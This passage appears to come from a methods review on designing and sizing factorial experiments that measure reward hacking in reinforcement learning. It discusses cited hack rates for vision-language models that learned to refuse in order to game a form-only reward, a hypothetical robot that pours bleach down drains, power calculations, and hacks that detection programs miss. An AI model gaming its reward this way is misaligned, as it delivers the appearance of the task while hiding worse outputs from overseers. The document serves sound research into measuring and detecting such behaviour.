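Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the layout a complete experiment needs. They trained models that take both images and text to decide whether to answer a question about an image or refuse it as unsafe. The design crosses four sizes of the Qwen3-VL model, three rewards and two datasets, one with clear cases and one with ambiguous ones. A much larger model from the same family judged which outputs were hacks.

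The first reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for mentions of things visible in the image. The table gives the hack rates for the clear cases.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Form only | With answer keywords | With image keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
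| 4 | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Unlike separate experiments, a crossed table like this lets us calculate the interaction. From the smallest model to the largest, the hack rate falls by 24.3 percentage points under the crudest reward and by 13.6 points when the reward checks the answer, so the interaction is −10.7 points. In relative terms, the two falls are nearly the same, at 57 and 53 percent. Most of the interaction therefore comes from the higher starting rate under the crudest reward, much as in the search model.

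Ambiguous data raised the hack rate by a roughly constant amount. Under the reward that checks the answer, it added 5.1, 3.3, 5.0 and 3.9 points from the smallest model to the largest. Model size and ambiguous data both affected the hack rate but barely interacted, at least in percentage points.

This size effect is the opposite of the one Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in their simulated environments, where larger networks earned less true reward under five of nine proxies. The results may differ because some exploits were harder to find than others. A larger network may be better at discovering an unobvious strategy, such as keeping a car off a highway to raise the average speed. Refusing to answer is easy for a model of any size, so extra ability helps mainly with the intended solution. However, the comparison is loose because the studies differ in almost everything else.

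The choice of measure also matters, because larger models hacked less but their outputs still often got worse. Under the crudest reward, the 32-billion-parameter model hacked in only 18.3 percent of cases, yet the judge rated 54.9 percent of its outputs worse than those it produced before reinforcement learning. The judge may also favour outputs that resemble its own, which would inflate the larger models' scores, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could affect their hack rates.

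Model size is a poor proxy for optimisation strength, and the choice of training algorithm is a slightly better one. One stress test compared three algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, using a reward of 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and a one-point penalty for any other output. With the smallest model, GRPO was the slowest to reach a high reward and led to the least hacking, which fits the usual claim that stronger optimisation produces more hacking. But with the 8-billion-parameter model, DAPO had the lowest hack rate, at 45.5 percent, down from 67.2 percent with the smallest model. The ranking of algorithms at one model size therefore may not hold at another.

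One of Yao and colleagues' conclusions could be misleading because their design omits some combinations of checker and task. Checking for image keywords raised the hack rate at every model size, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. On a different task, answering questions about charts, a language model checked the visual evidence instead, and the hack rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. The task changed along with the checker, although Yao and colleagues say that they held the intervention fixed and varied only how the evidence was checked. Their explanation, that an unreliable check creates something new to exploit, is plausible, but testing it would require both checkers on both tasks.

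None of this involves environment complexity. In every condition, the models see an image and a question and produce one response, and ambiguous cases offer no additional actions, tools or objects. An experimenter could still adapt the design by replacing model size with several lengths of training, and the two sets of data with a simple and a complex environment. Keeping a better and a worse reward as the third factor would show whether any interaction between training length and environment complexity depends on reward quality.

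### What each study varied

The table compares these experiments with the three from earlier sections that varied difficulty or complexity. "Drifted" means a factor probably changed along with another, without the experimenters controlling it.

| Study | Optimisation strength | Environment complexity | Reward quality | Task difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karwowski and colleagues, full grid | Varied | Varied, but tied to environment type | Varied | Little role, as an algorithm solved each environment exactly |
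| Karwowski and colleagues, one setting at a time | Varied | Varied (states or actions) | Same mixing proportions, but the angles drifted | Little role, for the same reason |
| Farquhar and colleagues, grid size | Varied through the horizon | Varied (more squares, same objects) | Same flaw in the reward, with varied noise in the approval | Drifted |
| Farquhar and colleagues, boxes needed to block the camera | Varied through the horizon | Fixed | Same flaw in the reward, with varied noise in the approval | Fixed, with varied exploit difficulty |
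| Zhao and colleagues | Varied (search steps), but reported separately from size | Varied (project size) | Drifted in the main results, varied in a separate experiment | Drifted |
| Yao and colleagues | Varied only indirectly (model size, algorithm) | Fixed | Varied (three rewards) | Drifted with ambiguity |
| Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt | Varied (network size, training steps) | Varied in separate runs | Varied (nine proxies) | Drifted |
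| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Differed between two finished models | Drifted with difficulty | Drifted | Varied |
| Hack-Verifiable Environments | Fixed (no training) | Fixed, except in the Tower of Hanoi | Fixed | Varied |

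## Laying out, sizing and analysing a full experiment

The cleaning robot that earns reward for using bleach is simple enough to illustrate a complete design. Its true reward is the area of floor it cleans, and an episode counts as a hack if the robot pours bleach down a drain. The experimenter makes three buildings from each floor plan: a bare one with a single drain, one with ten pictures added, and one with ten sinks added instead. The bare building needs a drain because without one its hack rate would be zero however long the robot trained, and some useful scales are undefined at zero.

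She trains three robots in each building, one for 2,000 steps, one for 10,000 and one for 50,000, which gives nine cells. She repeats all nine with many independently generated floor plans. A floor plan and its three buildings form a family. The proxy reward has to be equally good in all three buildings by her chosen measure. Three extra cells, with sinks and the original reward code, would let her also estimate complexity's total effect.

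She can train a separate robot for each training length, so that each run follows its own learning-rate schedule to the end. This takes 62,000 steps per building, only 24 percent more than training one robot for 50,000 steps and testing it at the two earlier points.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives invented hack rates after short, medium and long training. In the row for repeated search, the drain is one of 1,000 things the robot might try in the bare building. Pictures and sinks each double that number, and each sink is a new exploit. The robot tries one thing every 200 steps.

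| Hypothesis | Bare building | With pictures | With sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only optimisation strength matters | 1.0%, 4.9%, 22.1% | 1.0%, 4.9%, 22.1% | 1.0%, 4.9%, 22.1% |
| New exploits add a fixed amount | 1.0%, 4.9%, 22.1% | 1.0%, 4.9%, 22.1% | 11.0%, 14.9%, 32.1% |
| Training finds new exploits by repeated search | 1.0%, 4.9%, 22.1% | 0.5%, 2.5%, 11.8% | 5.4%, 24.1%, 74.8% |
| Size alone leads to hacking | 1.0%, 4.9%, 22.1% | 5.4%, 24.1%, 74.8% | 5.4%, 24.1%, 74.8% |

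Pictures and sinks enlarge the building equally, but only sinks add exploits, so the main comparison is between those two columns. Under repeated search, the interaction between short and long training is

(74.8 − 11.8) − (5.4 − 0.5) = 58.1 points.

In the other three rows it is zero. Comparing the sinks with the bare building would be much less informative, because if size alone led to hacking, that comparison would show an interaction of about 48 points, and without the pictures she would probably attribute it to the sinks.

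Wang and Huang's model and the view that complexity is harmless both predict the top row. The three extra cells would distinguish between the two.

The medium level guards against the possibility of long training making nearly every robot hack, whether with pictures or with sinks. Short and long training alone would then miss the difference between pictures and sinks at intermediate lengths.

### What counts as one observation

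Suppose she tests each robot in ten episodes. Ten episodes from one robot give less information than one episode from each of ten robots, because a robot that has learned to use the drain will probably use it again. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a simulation that follows a million data packets through one network in a single run. That run is one independent observation, and treating it as a million, a mistake called pseudoreplication, can make confidence intervals too narrow by more than a factor of ten.

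Luck in training can produce large differences between runs with identical settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seeds. It splits them into two groups of five and finds a statistically significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.0016). This was a single split on one simulated task, but it shows that a researcher with five runs per cell could easily mistake luck for an effect.

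Episodes are even more closely related if the agent remembers them. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three language models played ten games of Wordle in a row and kept their memory of earlier games. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. The first hack may have changed its later behaviour, or some sequences may have been prone to hacking from the start. Either way, the ten games should not be counted as ten independent observations.

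The buildings also need replication. Training nine hundred robots on one floor plan would give a precise estimate of the interaction on that plan, but the plan might have a quirk, such as a drain next to the robot's starting point. To draw conclusions about buildings in general, the experimenter needs many families.

Within each family, she should keep everything except the two factors as similar as possible. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate random-number generators for the agent and the environment. With a single generator, placing ten sinks would use up some of the random numbers, and the robot would start with a different neural network from the one in the bare building. Krishnamachari also advises running the conditions in a random order. Otherwise, a software update halfway through could affect mostly the long runs.

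### The model and its interaction term

Three robots train in each building, one for each length of training. Statisticians call this a split-plot design, after farm trials in which a whole field gets one kind of irrigation while strips within it get different seeds. Here the building is the field and the robots are the strips. A suitable model for the probability *P* that a given robot hacks in an episode is

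*g*(*P*) = μ + *S* + *C* + *SC* + *F* + *FS* + *FC* + *A*.

The function *g* sets the scale, and μ is an overall average. *S* is the effect of optimisation strength, *C* is the effect of the kind of building, and *SC* is the part that depends on their combination. These are fixed effects, with one value for each level or cell. The remaining terms are random effects, which vary by chance between families or robots. *F* allows some floor plans to be more prone to hacking than others, *FS* and *FC* allow the effects of training and additions to vary between floor plans, and *A* is the chance variation between individual robots. A model with both fixed and random effects is called a mixed model.

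The interaction is

*SC*(long, sinks) − *SC*(long, pictures) − *SC*(short, sinks) + *SC*(short, pictures).

If *g* leaves *P* unchanged, this is the difference of differences in percentage points. When she takes the same combination of *P* values within a family, every other term except *A* cancels, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This is the benefit of building all nine cells from one floor plan. With one robot per cell in each family, *A* also includes any difference in the interaction from one floor plan to another. She would need two robots per cell to separate that difference from luck.

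A simpler analysis respects the same structure. For each family, she calculates one difference of differences from the four robots concerned. If the robots with sinks hack in 8 of 10 episodes after long training and 1 of 10 after short training, and those with pictures hack in 2 of 10 and 0 of 10, the family's value is (80 − 10) − (20 − 0) = 50 percentage points. She then averages these values and uses the spread between families to calculate the confidence interval. Krishnamachari thinks summarising each independent unit this way is almost always the right start for a student paper. On a logarithmic scale, the mixed model becomes necessary because a robot with no hacks has no finite value.

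### How many families the experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment finds a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. At the usual 5 percent threshold, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have 80 percent power, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84).

Interactions need more data than main effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers *N* observations divided equally between the four cells of a two-by-two design, with a standard deviation of σ in each cell. A main effect compares two halves of the data, so its standard error is

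√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

The interaction combines four quarters, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*,

which is twice as large. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. The required sample grows with the square of that ratio, so it has to be 16 times as big.

An experiment with 80 percent power for the main effect would then have only 10 percent power for the interaction. Gelman also calculates that interactions that reached significance would appear, on average, more than three times their true size. A small experiment can therefore show a strong interaction that a larger one fails to reproduce.

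The factor of 16 holds only if the interaction is half the size of the main effect. In a 2023 follow-up with the same title, Gelman shows that the factor falls to 4 if the two are equal and to 1 if the interaction is twice as large, as happens when a treatment works in one group but not the other. The complexity argument predicts something closer to this last case. In the invented two-by-two table that introduced the interaction, the main effect of strength was 25 points and the interaction was 30, so the factor is (2 × 25/30)², or about 2.8.

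Real interactions may be much smaller. The four rates for DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero on standard and hard tasks, 0.6, 3.9, 13.9 and 22.3 percent, give an interaction of 5.1 points. A yes-or-no outcome with probability *P* has variance *P*(1 − *P*), so the four variances add up to

0.0060 + 0.0375 + 0.1197 + 0.1733 = 0.3364.

With *n* independent observations per cell, the standard error is √(0.3364/*n*). Setting 0.051 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

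*n* = 2.8² × 0.3364 / 0.051² ≈ 1,014.

These observations have to be independent. The intraclass correlation measures how alike episodes from the same environment are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than episodes from different environments, and 1 if they are identical. If the correlation is 0.2 and each environment supplies ten episodes, the required number of episodes rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 2,800 per cell.

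| Episodes per environment | Multiplier | Episodes per cell | Environments per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2,839 | 284 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 21,091 | 211 |

Increasing the episodes per environment from ten to a hundred reduces the number of environments needed by only about a quarter, so total testing rises more than sevenfold. However many episodes are run, the experiment still needs at least about 203 environments.

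The calculation treats every cell as if it used different environments. If half of the correlation came from features of the floor plan that cancel within a family, 183 families would be enough instead of 284. But these features are unlikely to cancel completely in percentage points, because a floor plan that encourages hacking can add little to the rate where it is only 0.6 percent.

A correlation of 0.2 may also be too low. Training often settles on one way of earning reward, and if every robot either always hacks or never does, the correlation is 1 and nine of each robot's ten episodes add no information. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, reports that scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, a comparison of two conditions needs about 16 runs in each to detect a difference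 of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes twice as many runs per cell, because it compares four cells instead of two. If half the robots always hack and half never do, the standard deviation is 50 points instead of 5, and she needs a hundred times as many runs.

Verma stresses that the standard deviation has to come from separate runs, because the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run measures something different. He also cut the number of runs needed for one claim from 56 to about 7 by using a training setup with less variable results. Doing the same would be worthwhile here if the steadier setup produced the same kinds of hacking, which she would have to check.

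For the robot, suppose the experimenter decides that an interaction smaller than 15 percentage points wouldn't change anyone's precautions. She expects long training to raise the hack rate from 2 to 10 percent with pictures and from 5 to 28 percent with sinks. The four cells' variances add up to 0.3587, so she needs 125 independent observations per cell, or 350 episodes after allowing for a correlation of 0.2. That requires 35 families of nine robots each, or 315 robots in total.

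These formulas are approximations. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that error rates can be inaccurate when data depart from a test's assumptions, and hack rates near zero violate those assumptions badly. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* describes a more flexible method. The experimenter generates artificial data from her model, analyses them exactly as she will analyse the real data, and repeats this many times. The power is the share of artificial experiments that show a significant interaction.

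### Choosing the scale before seeing the data

The experimenter also has to choose *g* in advance. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus explained why in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), using memory experiments. People's chance of recalling a word reflects how much information they have stored, but few theories specify exactly how. An interaction in the chance of recall may therefore correspond to a weaker interaction in the amount stored, to none, or to one in the opposite direction. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2011), Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues call an interaction removable if an order-preserving change of scale can eliminate it, which is true of all interactions except those that cross over. They found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of this 33 years after Loftus's article.

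A quick check is to compare the interaction with the main effects on an equal footing, as sums and differences of the same four cells. In the row for repeated search, those for short and long training with pictures and sinks give

- strength: (11.8 + 74.8) − (0.5 + 5.4) = 80.7
- sinks instead of pictures: (5.4 + 74.8) − (0.5 + 11.8) = 67.9
- interaction: 74.8 − 11.8 − 5.4 + 0.5 = 58.1.

According to the subtitle of *Buy three but get only two*, the smallest effect in such an analysis is "always uninterpretable". Here the smallest effect is the interaction, so a change of scale can remove it even though it is 58 points. Changing to the complementary log-log scale removes it.

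Loftus shows that an experimenter can conclude more if she knows something about the shape of the scale. Suppose the hack rate flattens out as the expected number of exploits found increases, as it does in the search model. A gap that widens towards higher hack rates must then reflect a widening gap in the number of exploits found, because the ceiling at 100 percent can only make gaps shrink.

The right scale also depends on what the result is for. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a mentoring programme that lowers the chance of quitting from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site staff and from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote staff. The programme prevents more resignations per hundred people on site, but a larger share of resignations among remote staff. A company short of staff should care about the number of resignations. For the same reason, percentage points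 are a sensible main scale for the robot experiment, with the complementary log-log scale as a planned second analysis. Rohrer and Arslan advise showing results on several scales if more than one is defensible. The experimenter still has to record their order of importance beforehand, or she can pick whichever scale gives the answer she hoped for.

She should test the interaction itself instead of testing the effect of the sinks separately at each level of training. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists separate tests as a common reason why underpowered studies seem to work, because researchers find one significant effect and one non-significant effect and conclude that the two differ. If sinks raise the hack rate by 12 points after long training and 7 after short training, each with a standard error of 5, only the 12-point effect is significant. But the two effects differ by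 5 points with a standard error of about 7, which is no evidence of an interaction.

With 35 families, the planned standard error is about 5.4 points, so the 95 percent interval would extend about 10.5 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would therefore rule out an interaction of 15 points, and reporting this is more useful than reporting only that the result was not significant.

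### Empty cells, full cells and serious hacks

If a cell contains no hacks, its observed log-odds are minus infinity, and an ordinary mixed model on that scale may fail to give a usable estimate. The true rate may still be above zero. With no hacks in *n* independent observations, its upper 95 percent limit is roughly 3/*n*, which is 2.4 percent for the planned 125. She can still calculate the interaction in percentage points, or use a model that pulls extreme estimates towards moderate values.

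For cells with hacking rates near 100 percent, it would help to record the training step at which each robot starts to hack. Two buildings in which every robot eventually hacks may still differ greatly in how soon hacking starts.

A hack rate also counts a splash of bleach the same as an emptied tank. Suppose that after long training, robots with pictures hack in 12 percent of episodes and lose 50 points of true reward each time, while robots with sinks hack in 75 percent and lose 8. The rates differ by a factor of about six, but the average loss is 6 points per episode in both cases. The experimenter should report the hack rate, the average loss of true reward per hack, and the average loss over all episodes. The last is the safest for comparing cells because it includes every episode. The loss per hack includes only episodes with hacks, which may come from different kinds of floor plan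 in different cells. Averages can also hide a few very large losses, so she should show the worst losses too.

### Hacks that nobody detects

The hack rates so far assume that the experimenter recognises every hack. A program that checks for known exploits may do this well in a bare building and badly in a complex one, where robots can find exploits that she never thought of. This could hide the very interaction she is looking for. Take true hack rates of 5 and 15 percent in a simple environment and 10 and 50 percent in a complex one, which is an interaction of 30 points. If the program detects 95 percent of hacks in the simple environment and half of those in the complex one, she observes

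25 − 5 − 14.25 + 4.75 = 10.5 points.

About two-thirds of the interaction has gone. More families would not help, since they would only make the wrong number more precise.

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of episodes in every cell, and the sample has to include episodes that the program did not flag. In the complex environment with strong optimisation, the program flags 25 percent of episodes, and a third of the remaining 75 percent are also hacks. If auditors examine 100 unflagged episodes and find 33 hacks, the corrected rate is 25 + 0.75 × 33, or about 50 percent. The audit adds a standard error of about 3.5 points, which has to go into the confidence interval. Auditors should also read some flagged episodes to find false alarms. They will see whether a building has sinks, but the experimenter can avoid telling them how long each robot trained.

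Thaman's audit shows why each cell needs its own sample. It found no hacks among 50 unflagged runs drawn from the whole benchmark, but up to about 6 percent of unflagged runs could still be hacks, which would add more than 5 points to an average hack rate of 6.5 percent. Fifty runs pooled from many conditions also can't show whether the program misses more hacks in some conditions than in others. Thaman describes the reported rates as lower bounds.

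*Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids the problem for exploits that its designers planted, because the software records every use of them. An experimenter could plant the same number of exploits in the simple and complex environments to test whether clutter affects their use, or plant more in the complex ones to imitate the effect of sinks. She would still miss any exploit she had not planted, so as a backup she can send the auditors every episode with a high proxy reward and a low true reward.

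### Cost, and what a smaller design gives up

An experiment with 315 robots in a small simulated building is cheap, but one with language-model agents is expensive. Thaman gives a cost of $5 to $50 per episode for the most advanced models, so the 3,150 test episodes would cost between about $16,000 and $160,000 before any training. With 284 families, testing would cost up to about $1.3 million. Cost is one reason to train small open models in text gridworlds instead. Çağatan and Zhao give another, which is that companies keep the training recipes of their leading models secret, making it impossible to isolate the effect of reward optimisation on those models.

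Estimating the main interaction requires only four of the nine cells, those with short and long training in the buildings with pictures and the buildings with sinks. Dropping the other five reduces the number of robots from 315 to 140. The experimenter could then no longer estimate the effect of size alone or see whether the gap between sinks and pictures peaked at medium training. If the budget is tight, dropping these cells is probably better than halving the number of families.

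She can also put more observations in the cells where outcomes vary most. For the four DeepSeek rates, allocating observations in proportion to each cell's standard deviation would cut the total from 4,056 to about 3,220. This allocation works only if she analyses the rates in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, the cell with a rate of 0.6 percent contributes about 80 percent of the uncertainty, so it would need more observations instead of fewer.

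Fractional designs, which run a carefully chosen part of a factorial experiment, are more dangerous. Suppose she wants to add reward quality as a third factor and, to avoid running all eight cells, chooses these four:

| | Simple environment | Complex environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimisation | Worse reward | Better reward |
| Strong optimisation | Better reward | Worse reward |

Each factor is balanced against each of the others, but no analysis of these four cells can separate the effect of the reward from the interaction between strength and complexity. Statisticians call such effects aliased. Suppose the worse reward adds 10 points to the hack rate and nothing else has any effect. The difference of differences is then 10 − 0 − 0 + 10 = 20 points, and she would report an interaction that doesn't exist.

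Adding task difficulty as a fourth factor gives 16 cells. In the standard half of them, the interaction between strength and complexity can't be separated from the one between reward quality and task difficulty, which could easily be real. A fifth factor, which could be how hard the exploit is to carry out, gives 32 cells, and a well-chosen half of these keeps all the two-factor interactions separate from each other. Each two-factor interaction is still aliased with the three-way interaction among the other three factors. For strength and complexity, this is the interaction of reward quality, task difficulty and exploit difficulty, which is probably small, though nobody has measured it.

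### When a pilot should change the plan

A pilot with five families and all nine cells takes 45 robots and is useful for finding faults in the design. It is far too small to estimate the interaction, because the estimate would have a standard error of about 14 points. Using the size of the pilot interaction to decide whether to go ahead would be little better than deciding at random.

Two levels of optimisation strength may turn out to be nearly the same. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that extending training on an easy set of programming tasks from 400 steps to 800 left both hack rates and performance nearly identical. An experiment using those two training lengths would effectively have had only one level. If the proxy reward barely rises between two levels in the pilot, the experimenter should move them further apart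 or strengthen the optimisation in another way. For language models, a simulator built by Deng and colleagues can give a first estimate with less compute than full training. It predicted how the onset of hacking shifted with model size, learning rate and the number of samples per problem. They recommend it for comparing the risk of different training recipes, not as an exact replacement for full training.

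She should also redesign the experiment if nearly all the cells have hack rates close to 0 or 100 percent, if a robot finds a way to earn reward from the pictures, or if the audit shows that the program misses many hacks. If she does, she should no longer include the pilot robots in the main analysis.

The pilot also gives a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation. If it is close to 1 instead of 0.2, she needs 125 families, which means 1,125 robots for the nine cells or 500 for the essential four. If she can't train 500, she should find a setup whose runs vary less or not run the experiment, because an underpowered experiment would probably miss a real interaction and would exaggerate any that it found. Once she has fixed the number of families, she should train them all before testing the interaction. Checking after every few families and stopping at the first significant result would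 raise the chance of a false positive well above 5 percent. To allow for stopping early, she can plan a single check halfway through, with a much stricter threshold.
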